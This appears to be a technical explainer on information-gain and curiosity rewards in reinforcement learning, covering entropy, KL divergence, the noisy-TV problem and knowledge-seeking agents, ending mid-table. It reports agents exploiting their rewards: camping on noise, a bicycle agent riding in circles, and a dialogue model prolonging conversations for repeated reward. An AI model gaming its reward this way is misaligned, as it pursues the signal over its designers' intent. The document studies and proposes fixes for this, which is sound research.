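# Information-gain rewards and unpredictable events: why an agent may watch a random world instead of controlling it

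## Background: beliefs, uncertainty and rewards without a task

Some designers give an artificial agent no task, such as winning a game or reaching a place, and instead reward it for reducing its uncertainty about the world. Suppose such an agent is in a room with two moving dots. It sees only the squares around it, so it can rarely watch both dots at once. It can look at the dots, or it can permanently freeze any dot in view.

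In *Information is Power* (2021), Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues built a room of this kind. An agent rewarded for information gain sought out the dots, watched them and left them moving, even though freezing them would seem the better way to end up certain, since a frozen dot stays where the agent last saw it. The explanation is mostly arithmetic and depends on how the reward defines a reduction in uncertainty and the starting point it measures from.

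### Why anyone rewards an agent without a task

In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. At each step, the agent picks an action, the world changes, and the agent receives a new observation and a number, the reward. Its rule for picking actions is called its policy. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected sum of rewards, usually with later rewards counting somewhat less than earlier ones.

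Normally the reward comes from the task, such as the score in a game or the distance to a goal. This is an extrinsic reward, and it works well when it arrives after almost every action but badly when it is rare. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022) gives the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* as the standard example of rare rewards. The player moves between rooms and picks up keys and torches, and the reward comes only on finding an object or reaching the exit of a room. An agent that starts out pressing buttons at random almost never gets a first reward, and without one it has nothing to learn from. The designer could add hand-made rewards for progress along the way, but these need expert knowledge and often go wrong in unexpected ways. In a navigation task they can also be circular, because to reward each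 step toward the goal properly, the designer must already be able to compute the shortest path, which is the problem the agent was meant to solve.

An agent computes an intrinsic reward from its own observations and beliefs, without regard to success at a task. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, adds that the calculation may use only what the agent has observed in its lifetime, not hidden properties of the environment. The idea comes from psychology. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, traces it to Harlow's observation in 1950 that monkeys will work at puzzles without any outside incentive, and credits Barto and colleagues with bringing it into reinforcement learning in 2004.

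Aubret and colleagues call a reward intrinsic if it compares pieces of information without regard to what they mean. They class looking for food out of hunger as extrinsic motivation, even though hunger comes from inside the body. An agent with an intrinsic reward for unfamiliar sights, for example, earns reward when it first sees a key because the image is new, not because the key opens a door.

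Designers most often use an intrinsic reward as a bonus added to the task reward. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) gives the usual formula, r = rᵉ + β·rⁱ, where rᵉ is the extrinsic (task) reward, rⁱ is the intrinsic reward and β is a weight. Designers typically set β by hand, although its value can strongly affect learning, according to *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026). A task reward in the sum can pull the agent away from odd behaviour that the bonus favours.

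Other agents get no task reward. In *CIG* (2026), the agent does not know the laws of its world, and it constructs its own reward and maximizes only that. The argument for training this way is that a general-purpose agent should understand its surroundings before it is given a task. Aubret and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned, without a task, the skill of going to the far right of its world. If a later task places a goal there, the agent can reach it with one decision, and it still has the skill if the goal moves. The agent in the room of dots also has no task reward, so only the intrinsic reward determines whether it watches the dots or freezes them.

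### How an agent keeps track of what it cannot see

That agent also never sees the whole room. The hidden state is the actual condition of the room at a given moment, including the position of every dot, and each observation shows part of it. The standard mathematical description of such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP).

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes a robot in an office building where many corridors look alike. The robot may be almost certain that it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, with some chance that it is on the fifth. A single best guess would leave out this uncertainty, and an uncertain robot may do well to stop and read the signs. The agent therefore keeps a probability for every possible state, given everything it has seen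 and done. This distribution is its belief. A correctly computed belief also replaces memory, because further detail about past actions or observations would add no information about the present state.

To maintain a belief, the agent needs a model of how the state tends to change after each action and how likely each observation is in each state. Kaelbling and colleagues assume the agent has a correct model from the start. More recent agents often learn one from experience, and a learned model of this kind is called a world model.

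One cycle then runs as follows. The agent chooses an action, predicts where that action will leave the world, acts, observes, and corrects the prediction. In symbols, with b for the old belief, a for the action and o for the observation:

Predict: b⁻(s′) = Σₛ T(s, a, s′) · b(s)

Update: b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · b⁻(s′) / Pr(o)

T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a turns state s into state s′, and O(s′, a, o) is the probability of seeing o once the world is in s′. Dividing by Pr(o), the overall probability of o, makes the new probabilities add up to one. The predictive belief b⁻ is the agent's distribution over the next state just before o arrives, and b′ is the updated belief.

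Kaelbling and colleagues give a small example with four cells in a row. The third cell has a star in it, and the other three look identical. A move succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise goes the opposite way. An agent that runs into a wall stays put. At first the agent knows only that it is not at the star. It then moves east twice and sees no star either time. The table below shows their numbers and adds the predictive beliefs and each distribution's entropy, a measure of uncertainty defined in the next part.

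| Moment | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 (star) | Cell 4 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 | 1.58 bits |
| Moved east, not yet looked | 0.067 | 0.300 | 0.333 | 0.300 | 1.83 bits |
| Saw no star | 0.100 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.450 | 1.37 bits |
| Moved east again, not yet looked | 0.055 | 0.090 | 0.450 | 0.405 | 1.59 bits |
| Saw no star again | 0.100 | 0.164 | 0 | 0.736 | 1.08 bits |

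Each move adds uncertainty, because the agent cannot be sure that the move worked, and each look removes some. The size of the gain from looking therefore depends on which earlier belief it is measured against. The first look removes 0.46 bits relative to the predictive belief, but over the whole cycle of moving and looking the agent becomes only about 0.2 bits more certain.

Gustafsson and Hendeby's *Bayes Optimal Filter Recursion* calls the predictive belief the "prior", as engineers commonly do, but that word could also mean the belief at the end of the previous step, so the two are easy to confuse. Learned world models also keep separate beliefs from before and after a new observation. In DreamerV3, a well-known example that Belikov describes, one network predicts the next state from the history alone, and another estimates it from the history plus the new observation. Training moves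 the prediction toward the estimate.

A POMDP does not separate actions that change the world from actions that gather information. Most actions do both. For example, a robot that stops to ask for directions loses time, and one that drives into a wall learns that the corridor is a dead end. With an ordinary task reward, information is worth gathering only if the better decisions it allows gain more reward than is lost in gathering it. An agent rewarded for information itself can also gain reward by learning facts that it will never use.

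### Entropy, KL divergence and mutual information

Entropy is the average uncertainty of a distribution, measured in bits: H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). A certain outcome has an entropy of 0 bits, a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits, and a fair coin has 1 bit. Spreading the probability evenly over more outcomes raises the entropy, so ten equally likely outcomes have 3.32 bits.

Unlike entropy, which describes one distribution, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two: KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x)/Q(x)]. When Q is the agent's belief before an observation and P its belief after, the KL divergence measures how much the observation changed that belief. Moving from "fair coin" to "90% heads" gives a divergence of 0.53 bits. The order matters, since the reverse change gives 0.74 bits.

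That second move can happen, and it shows why a KL divergence is not the same as a fall in entropy. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that a covered coin shows heads, and a witness who is right nine times in ten reports tails. The report cancels the agent's prior belief and leaves it at 50–50. Its entropy has risen from 0.47 bits to 1 bit, so it is less certain than before, but the KL divergence of its new belief from its old one is 0.74 bits. KL divergence is never negative, so an agent rewarded for it gains from any change in belief, whether it becomes more or less certain.

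The two measures have the same average, called the mutual information. For X and Y, it is I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), the expected fall in uncertainty about X from learning Y, where H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains. If a fair coin lies under a cup and the same witness reports on it, the report carries 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits about the coin. The expected KL divergence from the belief before the report to the belief after it is also 0.53 bits, and the two quantities are always equal for an agent that updates correctly. In the row of cells, the agent that has just moved east for the first time has a one-in-three chance of seeing the star, which would remove all 1.83 bits of uncertainty, and a two-in-three chance of seeing nothing, which would remove 0.46 bits. The expected information gain from looking is therefore 0.92 bits.

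### The current state and the laws of the world

The agent in the room may be uncertain about the current state (where the dots are now), which changes from step to step. It may also be uncertain about the laws of the world (how dots move, such as how often they turn or what they do at a wall), which stay fixed.

A coin toss shows the difference between uncertainty about an outcome and uncertainty about the process that produces it. Someone tosses a coin under a cup, and the coin is equally likely to be fair or to be biased to land heads 90% of the time. Lifting the cup removes all 0.88 bits of uncertainty about how the coin landed, but only 0.15 bits of uncertainty about which kind of coin it is. After enough further tosses, an observer will be almost certain which kind it is but still unable to predict the next toss with certainty.

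The laws need not be laws of motion. In *Learning to Explore Hidden Kinematics for Articulated Object Manipulation* (2026), a robot handles an object with a hidden joint and has to find out what type of joint it is and where its axis lies. The object moves, but those facts about it do not. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, imagine a machine with an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At startup the agent can either inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, or switch on a display that answers button presses with partly random digits and colours. The agent already knows the probabilities behind the display. It cannot predict the next colour, and seeing it teaches the agent nothing about which machine it has. (A source of endless random observations like this goes by the name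 "noisy TV".)

As Belikov warns, researchers use "information gain" for both kinds of learning. In *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), it means a fall in the entropy of the model's parameters, so it concerns the laws. This usage goes back to Lindley in 1956. The agent that watched the dots was instead rewarded for information about the state. Some systems reward both. The agent in *Hierarchical Belief Modeling for Zero-Shot Opponent Adaptation in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Navigation* (2026) plays a series of matches on a map with hidden relics. Its bonus has one term for the game's hidden parameters and another for the relics' locations, and each term rewards the fall in entropy since the previous step's belief.

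Rhinehart and colleagues measure information gain from the model's prediction for the next step, rather than from its last belief. These starting points are the same for something that never changes, because the prediction is the last belief carried over, but they differ for a moving dot, as they did in the row of cells.

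## What surprise, prediction error and information gain each reward

The agent in the room of dots earned reward when its belief changed. Many designers instead reward an agent for failing to predict what it sees next, or for getting better at predicting it. Researchers call all of these rewards curiosity. They tend to favour similar behaviour in a world without chance, but can favour quite different behaviour when some events are random.

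### Five signals

Let h stand for everything the agent has seen and done so far, including the action it has just taken, and o for the observation that follows. Surprise is the negative log probability that the agent had given to o:

Surprise = −log₂ Pr(o|h)

An observation has a surprise of 0 bits if the agent was sure of it, 1 bit if the agent gave it a probability of one half, and about 10 bits if the agent gave it a probability of one in a thousand. The agent can compute the surprise of an observation o only after seeing it. Beforehand, it can compute its expected surprise, which is the entropy of its prediction, H(O|h).

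Squared prediction error does without probabilities. The model makes a single guess ô, such as a brightness for every pixel, and the error is the squared distance between the guess and the observation:

Squared prediction error = ‖o − ô‖²

If a model's prediction is a bell curve of fixed width centred on ô, its surprise is the squared error times one constant plus another, so researchers often treat surprise and prediction error as a single idea. The best single guess about a random quantity is its average, and training cannot lower the expected squared error below that of this guess, which is the quantity's variance. Pathak and colleagues (2017) point out in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* that a robot's limbs do not move exactly as commanded and that the world around it is also partly random.

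State information gain is the KL divergence of the updated belief b′ from the predictive belief b⁻:

State information gain = KL(b′‖b⁻) = Σₛ b′(s) log₂ [b′(s)/b⁻(s)]

Information gain is also known only after the observation. Its expected value beforehand is the mutual information I(O;S|h), where S is the hidden state when the agent looks.

Model information gain applies the same formula to the agent's beliefs about the laws of its world, written θ:

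Model information gain = KL(p(θ|h,o)‖p(θ|h))

Expected information gain is I(O;Θ|h). *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) also uses another common name for information gain, Bayesian surprise, citing Itti and Baldi (2009). That name can be confusing because an extremely improbable observation can leave the agent's beliefs about the laws unchanged.

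Learning progress compares the model before and after it has learned from o:

Learning progress = log₂ p_new(o|h) − log₂ p_old(o|h)

A positive value means that o is less surprising under the updated model than under the old one. For the coin that may be fair or biased, seeing one toss gives 0.15 bits of model information gain on average, but a learner that updates perfectly gets 0.24 bits of expected learning progress. The second figure is higher because the formula tests the model on the same toss it has just learned from. For the same reason, a neural network that partly memorizes a random picture would register some progress on it, although it could predict the next random picture no better. Elmoznino and colleagues describe an alternative that tests the model on later observations.

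An agent that learns by trial and error can use the after-the-fact values directly, since averaging over many episodes turns them into expectations. A planning agent needs the expectations in advance. After-the-fact and expected values also add up differently, as *Planning to Be Surprised* (Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber, 2011) shows for model information gain. The paper simulates a learner that sees 1,000 samples from a source with three possible outcomes and updates its beliefs about the three probabilities after each one. Every sample moves the beliefs a little, so the sum of the gains keeps rising. But some samples move the beliefs back towards their starting point, so the distance from the starting beliefs goes up and down, and it can end far below the sum. An agent with a large total may therefore hold beliefs close to those it started with. The sum matches the distance only in expectation,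 before the agent has seen the outcomes.

### What expected surprise contains

The expected surprise, H(O|h), splits into parts that correspond to different things an agent could learn. The derivation uses only the definition of conditional mutual information, which Aubret and colleagues give as I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z).

Suppose the agent could first learn the laws of its world for certain. Its average uncertainty about the next observation would fall from H(O|h) to H(O|Θ,h), and the size of that fall is I(O;Θ|h). Suppose it could then learn the hidden state as well. The uncertainty would fall again, to H(O|S,Θ,h), and the size of this fall is I(O;S|Θ,h). What remains is irreducible noise, because the agent now knows everything there is to know about the state and the laws and still cannot predict the observation. Adding the pieces back together gives

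H(O|h) = I(O;Θ|h) + I(O;S|Θ,h) + H(O|S,Θ,h)

or, in words,

expected surprise = information about the laws + information about the state, given the laws + irreducible noise.

The coin under the cup can supply all three if it may be fair or biased and the agent cannot lift the cup, but only hears from the witness who is right nine times in ten. The laws are whether the coin is fair or biased, and the state is which side is up.

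| Part of the expected surprise | Bits |
|---|---|
| Information about the type of coin | 0.085 |
| Information about the side that is up, given the type | 0.371 |
| Irreducible noise (the witness's mistakes) | 0.469 |
| Total | 0.925 |

An agent rewarded for surprise would expect 0.925 bits from this report, about half of them due to the witness's unreliability. Model information gain is 0.085 bits. State information gain is 0.456 bits, the sum of the first two rows, because while the agent is unsure of the coin's type, some of the report's information about which side is up is also evidence about the type. Once the agent knows the type, only the information about the side remains. For a perfect learner, learning progress also comes only from the laws, though it need not equal model information gain. Squared prediction error combines all three parts on a different scale.

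The decomposition assumes an agent whose probabilities are right given what it has seen. A real model also makes mistakes, which add further surprise, and this is a problem for prediction-error rewards in practice. Burda and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, observe that a poor learning algorithm, too simple a model or a partial view of the world can make events unpredictable to an agent and affect its behaviour in the same way as true randomness.

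Elmoznino and colleagues prove a two-part version of the result for worlds that the agent sees in full. In this version, expected surprise is the information about the laws plus what they call aleatoric entropy, which is everything that would stay unpredictable to someone who knew the laws. The random movement of a visible object counts as aleatoric entropy here, while the three-part version counts the object's new position as information about the state. Both are correct, because the object's latest move is noise to an agent trying to learn only the laws but informative to one trying to learn where things are.

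The two kinds of information also last for different lengths of time. Sun and colleagues consider a coin whose bias is initially equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The total information T flips are expected to give about the bias grows only logarithmically with T. For 100 flips, it is about 2.7 bits out of roughly 75 bits of expected surprise. The other 72 or so bits are information about the state if the agent's model keeps track of how the coin has landed, and noise if it doesn't.

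A reward meant only for knowledge of the laws can also reward knowledge of the state. Elmoznino and colleagues tested a reward for how much an observation improves the predictions of everything that comes after it. They compared a model's predictions of the rest of the episode with and without the observation. In expectation, this reward equals the information about the laws, plus the information that the present state gives about the next one when the laws are already known, minus a correction that vanishes as episodes get longer. The second term stays positive for something like a wandering dot, which moves unpredictably but never far in one step, so seeing where it is now always helps to predict where it will be next. Elmoznino and colleagues treat this term as a bias because they want an agent that learns the laws.

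### A die and a screen of random pixels

Someone throws a fair die at every step and the agent sees how it lands. The agent already knows that the die is fair, and its world model includes the upper face as part of the state. Before each throw lands, the predictive belief gives every face a probability of 1/6. After the agent sees, say, a four, the updated belief gives the four a probability of 1. The KL divergence between them has only one nonzero term, 1 × log₂(1 ÷ 1/6) = log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits. Every later throw yields another 2.58 bits, because no throw makes the next one easier to predict, but the agent learns nothing about the laws governing the die.

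The die could instead be a screen of 200 pixels, each of which turns black or white at random whenever the agent looks. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) has such screens throughout one half of a test world, a 30-by-30 grid. If the model stores only the agent's position in the grid, updating the belief multiplies the probability of each position s by O(s, a, o), the chance of seeing that picture there, and divides it by Pr(o). Every picture is equally likely in every cell of the random half, so for an agent that knows it is in that half, O(s, a, o) is the same for all the positions it considers possible and therefore equals Pr(o). The two cancel, so the belief does not change and the state information gain is zero.

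The surprise is 200 bits each time the agent looks at the screen. With black as 0 and white as 1, the best guess for each pixel is 0.5. That guess is always off by 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25 per pixel and 50 for the whole screen. *Curiosity-Critic* gives the square root of that total, about 7.07, as the minimum prediction error in the random half, however long the model trains.

If the model stores the 200 pixels as part of the state, the state information gain becomes 200 bits, even though the screen behaves as before. The predictive belief now covers 2²⁰⁰ equally likely pictures, and the look picks out one of them.

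| Each new observation, for an agent that knows the odds | Surprise | Mean squared error | State information gain | Model information gain | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die, with the upper face stored as state | 2.58 bits | 2.92 | 2.58 bits | 0 | 0 |
| Random screen, with the pixels not stored | 200 bits | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random screen, with the pixels stored as state | 200 bits | 50 | 200 bits | 0 | 0 |

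(The die's squared error assumes a guess of 3.5, the average of the faces. Relabelling the faces 10 to 60 would multiply it by 100 and leave the other columns alone.)

An agent rewarded for state information gain ignores a random screen only if its model does not count the pixels as state. A designer can specify this when writing a model by hand, but in a learned world model it depends on training. DreamerV3, for instance, includes a network that reconstructs each observation from the model's internal state, as Belikov describes. Training penalizes reconstruction errors, which are unavoidable unless the internal state contains the random pixels. But storing them widens the gap between the predicted and the estimated state, which training also penalizes. Whether the model stores the pixels depends on how the designer weights the two penalties and on how much the internal state can hold.

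The same choice affects rewards for novelty. *Curiosity-Critic* compares two versions of random network distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another whose weights are random and fixed. The imitation is usually poor on unfamiliar inputs, so its error can measure novelty. One version receives the agent's row and column, and the other receives the 200 pixels. The row and column of a cell in the random half become familiar after a few visits, but the pixels form a new picture on practically every visit.

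Leaving everything random out of the state would be a poor solution, because an agent playing a dice game needs to know what it rolled, and a robot needs to know where the people around it went. The position of a wandering dot belongs in the model for the same reason. An agent rewarded for state information gain will then earn reward each time it finds out where the dot went.

### The noisy television

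According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), a 1991 paper by Schmidhuber used prediction error directly as a reward. Another of his papers from that year described the trouble that random events cause for such an agent and proposed rewarding decreases in prediction error over time instead. This was the first form of learning progress.

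By 2018 the standard thought experiment for this problem was a television that shows something unpredictable every time the agent presses a button. Burda and colleagues put one in a simulated maze and trained agents there with a reward for prediction error. The television drastically slowed learning, though in long enough runs some agents still learned to reach the maze's goal reliably.

One of the agents in that maze had some protection against noise. It measured its prediction errors on inverse dynamics features, a summary of the scene that a network learns by working out which action the agent took from the views before and after it. This training does not require the summary to include things the agent cannot affect, such as leaves moving in the wind, so their randomness should produce no reward. Choosing these features is another decision about what counts as state. The protection failed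 for the television because the agent changes the channel by pressing the button, so the features include the picture, which is still random.

Belikov expects agents to get stuck in some such way under every information-based reward, and thinks changes to the agent alone probably cannot prevent it. Belikov suggests changing the world instead, for example by giving the agent an energy supply that runs down, so that it eventually has to leave the television to recharge. Another group of researchers had already changed the reward so that noise no longer attracted the agent.

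### Agents hooked on noise

These researchers study idealized agents, the best known of which is AIXI. AIXI is a mathematical agent that considers every world a computer program could describe, gives simpler worlds more weight, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) replaces the external reward with a reward for knowledge, so that the agent doesn't need a teacher to define its tasks.

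A knowledge-seeking agent has a list of hypotheses, each a complete description of how its world might work, and a weight for each one, which is the probability that it is true. If hypothesis ν has weight w_ν and gives the next observation e a probability of ν(e), the agent's own prediction is the weighted average ξ(e) = Σ w_ν · ν(e). Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, a thesis that presents a browser-based implementation of such agents, compares three ways of rewarding them:

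- The Shannon agent earns −log ξ(e), which is surprise.
- The Square agent earns −ξ(e), so it also prefers improbable observations, but its reward can never rise above zero.
- The Kullback–Leibler agent earns the fall in the entropy of its weights. On average this equals its model information gain.

*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) calls the Shannon agent entropy-seeking and the Kullback–Leibler agent information-seeking. The two differ only in a world with chance. If every hypothesis determines exactly what will happen next, the agent can be unsure of the next observation only because it is unsure which hypothesis is true, so all of its expected surprise is information about the world's laws. But if a tile shows one of N equally likely pictures at random, the Shannon agent earns log₂ N bits per look for as long as it stays, and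 the designer can make N as large as they like.

Aslanides built that trap and called the demonstration "Hooked on noise". The agents move through a maze on a 10 by 10 grid and normally sense only whether the four neighbouring tiles are walls. A tile next to the starting point produces random observations, with so many possibilities that each one is less probable than anything the agent could expect to find by exploring. The Shannon and Square agents stayed at the tile and stopped exploring. The Kullback–Leibler agent ignored the tile and explored the maze as usual. Aslanides chose the position and richness of the noise to make the trap work, so the result demonstrates the mechanism but gives little evidence of how often an agent would meet such a trap by accident.

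Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) introduce the Kullback–Leibler agent in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments* and prove that it "does not consider noise to be information". The same cancellation occurs as with the random screen, but over hypotheses about the world instead of positions in a grid. After each observation e, the agent multiplies the weight of every hypothesis by ν(e)/ξ(e), the probability that hypothesis gave e divided by the probability the agent gave it. All the hypotheses give each picture on the random tile the same probability, so the ratio is 1, no weight changes, and the agent receives no reward. Its expected reward is the average divergence between each hypothesis's predictions and its own, so it goes where its hypotheses make different predictions. Orseau and colleagues also show that the agent avoids traps it could never escape and learns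 to predict the consequences even of actions it does not take.

This immunity, too, depends on the model. If the agent's list contained only worlds without chance, it could describe a random tile only through a huge number of separate hypotheses, each with its own fixed sequence of pictures. Every new picture would rule out most of the remaining hypotheses and shift the weights, so the agent would count the noise as knowledge. Orseau describes the 2011 agent's weakness in similar terms in an interview with the research institute MIRI, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013). That agent worked properly only in deterministic worlds, and in others "it may stare at a detuned TV screen forever". The 2013 agent allows for hypotheses in which some things are random.

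Aslanides also ran the three agents in the same maze without the noise tile. One tile is a dispenser that gives a reward at random with probability 3/4, though the agents' objectives ignore this reward. In one condition, the agent was given the maze layout and had to learn only where the dispenser was. In the other, it also had to learn the layout, with each tile learned separately. The table shows the mean percentage of reachable tiles each agent had visited after 200 steps, with one standard deviation, over 50 runs.

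| Agent | Only the dispenser's place unknown | Layout unknown too |
|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler | 77.2 ± 20.6 | 98.8 ± 0.9 |
| Square | 66.2 ± 27.4 | 86.9 ± 7.8 |
| Shannon | 65.9 ± 29.6 | 72.7 ± 10.0 |

The Kullback–Leibler agent explored clearly more than the others when the layout was unknown, but when the agents only had to find the dispenser, the differences were small compared with the spread between runs. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) explain in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* that, in the second case, the Shannon and Square agents stay beside the dispenser once they find it, as they did beside the noise tile, because its irregular payouts are the only thing left in the maze that they cannot predict. Once the Kullback–Leibler agent finds the dispenser, it has learned everything its hypotheses left open, so every action earns it zero reward and it wanders through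 the maze at random.

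## Why watching a random object keeps paying

An agent rewarded for learning the laws of its world eventually runs out of things to learn, as the Kullback–Leibler agent did once it had found the dispenser. An agent rewarded for state information gain always has more to learn while the state keeps changing unpredictably. If an object keeps moving at random, each observation reduces the agent's uncertainty about where it is, the next move increases that uncertainty, and the agent earns reward for reducing it again.

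### Adding up the gains

The agent in the row of four cells went through two rounds of this. Its two looks removed 0.97 bits of uncertainty, but its two unreliable moves added 0.47 bits, so it ended only 0.50 bits more certain than it began.

The same bookkeeping works for any number of steps. Let H(b₀) be the entropy of the agent's belief at the start, H(b⁻ₜ) the entropy of its predictive belief at step t, and H(bₜ) the entropy after it has looked. The state information gain at step t is, on average, the fall from H(b⁻ₜ) to H(bₜ). Let mₜ be the change that comes before the look, while the world moves:

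mₜ = H(b⁻ₜ) − H(bₜ₋₁)

The average gain at step t is then H(bₜ₋₁) + mₜ − H(bₜ). When the gains from steps 1 to T are added up, every entropy between the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels. With E for an average over everything the agent might see, this leaves

Expected total gain = H(b₀) + E[m₁ + m₂ + … + m_T] − E[H(b_T)]

or, in words,

expected total gain = starting uncertainty + uncertainty added by the world's motion − final uncertainty.

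The identity holds only on average, since the KL divergence and the fall in entropy can differ for a single observation.

If the unknown never changes, every m is zero. The total is then the starting uncertainty minus the final uncertainty, and since entropy cannot fall below zero, the agent can never expect more than it was uncertain about at the start. The game in *Hierarchical Belief Modeling for Zero-Shot Opponent Adaptation in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Navigation* is an example. Certain tiles near the relics score points, and the agent has to find out which. The game draws these tiles at random once per episode and keeps them for all five matches of 100 steps each. A tile either scores or doesn't, so over those 500 steps it can contribute at most 1 bit, multiplied by the weight of the bonus. (The ceiling is less strict for unknown quantities on a continuous scale, whose entropy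 can be negative.)

If the state changes at random, each step adds another m term and the total grows without limit. The starting and final uncertainties matter less as the run gets longer, because a state with N possible values has at most log₂ N bits of entropy. The agent's average reward per step therefore approaches the average uncertainty that the world's motion adds per step. For a fair die, this is 2.58 bits per throw. Belikov uses the die as an example of what he calls "camping on a toy".

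The object's random moves keep adding uncertainty only if the agent keeps looking. Once the agent's belief is spread evenly over every possible position, further random moves don't change it, and m falls to zero. Looking narrows the belief, so the next move can spread it out again.

The m terms can also be negative. Someone who sweeps loose screws from all over a table into a tray knows where they are without looking. The action itself reduced their uncertainty, so the state information gain is zero, and looking into the tray later earns no reward either. The reward counts only the uncertainty that observations remove, so an agent gets no reward for making the world predictable.

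### Subtracting the rises

State information gain rewards an agent whenever a look reduces its uncertainty, but doesn't penalise it for the rise in uncertainty before the look. Other rewards have had the same flaw. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal, rewarding it for progress towards the goal without penalising it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles, earning reward on the part of each loop that took it closer to the goal. Similarly, an agent watching a wandering dot repeatedly becomes less certain about the dot and then earns reward for becoming certain again.

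The obvious fix is to reward the full change in entropy from one updated belief to the next, H(bₜ₋₁) − H(bₜ). Increases in entropy then reduce the agent's reward, the m terms disappear, and the total is H(b₀) − H(b_T), however long the episode lasts. An agent that watched the dots throughout the episode would receive no more reward than one that found them just before the end.

Satsangi, Lim and colleagues (2020) define expected information gain in this second way in *Maximizing Information Gain in Partially Observable Environments via Prediction Rewards*, and the bonus for relic tiles uses the same definition. Two agents can therefore both have a reward called information gain even though only one has a reason to watch forever.

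The cancellation is not quite exact if later rewards count less than earlier ones. Suppose each step reduces the weight of a reward by a factor γ, such as 0.99. The total over an endless run is then

H(b₀) − (1 − γ) · [H(b₁) + γH(b₂) + γ²H(b₃) + …]

The total reward still cannot exceed the starting uncertainty, H(b₀), but the agent now has a weak incentive to be certain at every step. Rewarding H(bₜ₋₁) − γH(bₜ) instead makes the terms cancel completely, so every policy earns exactly H(b₀).

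That last formula is a case of potential-based reward shaping, which designers use to speed up learning without changing what the agent should finally do. They choose a potential function Φ that scores how promising each state looks, then add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the task reward whenever the agent goes from state s to state s′. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that a bonus of this form leaves the optimal policies unchanged, and that other bonuses can make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment. *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process* (2019) describes the original motivation for the method as keeping the expected total reward around a loop unchanged, so that the agent gains nothing by going in circles.

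Eck, Soh and colleagues (2013), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for POMDPs*, extended the method from states to beliefs and suggested the certainty of the belief as one possible potential. If the potential Φ is minus the entropy of the belief, the bonus is H(b) − γH(b′), the formula above. The theorem carries over to beliefs because shaping shifts the long-run value of every action available in a given belief by the same amount, so the best action doesn't change. *Optimal policies for Bayesian olfactory search in turbulent flows* (2022) gives this argument for an agent that tracks down the source of a smell.

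By this theorem, the bonus has no effect on an agent without a task, because every policy is equally good without task reward and shaping keeps it that way. The only exception is when episodes end, because the guarantee then requires a potential of zero in every final state (*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, 2026). If the designer uses entropy without setting it to zero in those states, the agent gains by being certain at the end.

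Shaping is useful when an agent has a task it is not yet good at. Eck and colleagues tested it on a standard problem in which an agent earns 10 points for sampling a good rock, loses 10 for sampling a bad one, and earns 10 for leaving the grid. The agent can check rocks before sampling them. A planner that looks only a few steps ahead tends to leave for the sure 10 points. All three potentials they tried improved the score at the shortest planning horizons, and the best by far favoured becoming certain about the rocks before leaving. This is consistent with the theorem, which is about optimal plans, because a short-sighted planner does not find those. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) similarly uses a potential over beliefs, for an agent that is unsure which stage of its task it has reached.

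In *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared rewards with and without the previous turn's value subtracted. They trained a language model to teach a simulated student who preferred either lectures or hands-on activities, while a second model guessed the preference after every turn. One version of the teacher earned reward at each turn for the probability that the second model gave to the true preference. It learned to prolong the conversation, since every extra turn earned reward again for the same knowledge. Another version, which earned reward only for the rise in the logarithm of that probability since the previous turn, did not learn to prolong the conversation.

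The effect on quality is less clear. An automated judge preferred the second version's conversations in 81% of pairs, but the two rewards differ in both the logarithm and the subtraction. When Wan and colleagues left out the logarithm and changed only the subtraction, the figure was 54.5%.

### An object in two cells

A small example shows how large these incentives are. An object is in either the left or the right cell, and at every step it switches cells with probability 0.1. The agent knows these rules, and when it looks, it sees without error which cell the object is in.

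After a look, the agent is certain which cell the object is in. The object may then move, so the agent's belief becomes 90% for the old cell and 10% for the other, which has an entropy of 0.469 bits. The next look removes all of this uncertainty, so an agent that watches at every step earns 0.469 bits per step for as long as it keeps watching.

Suppose the agent can also act on the object before it looks again. It could freeze the object permanently, make it switch every time, or stir it, which raises the probability of a switch to 0.5.

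| Before the next look, the agent | Chance of a switch | Entropy before the look | Entropy after the look | State information gain | Change over the whole step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
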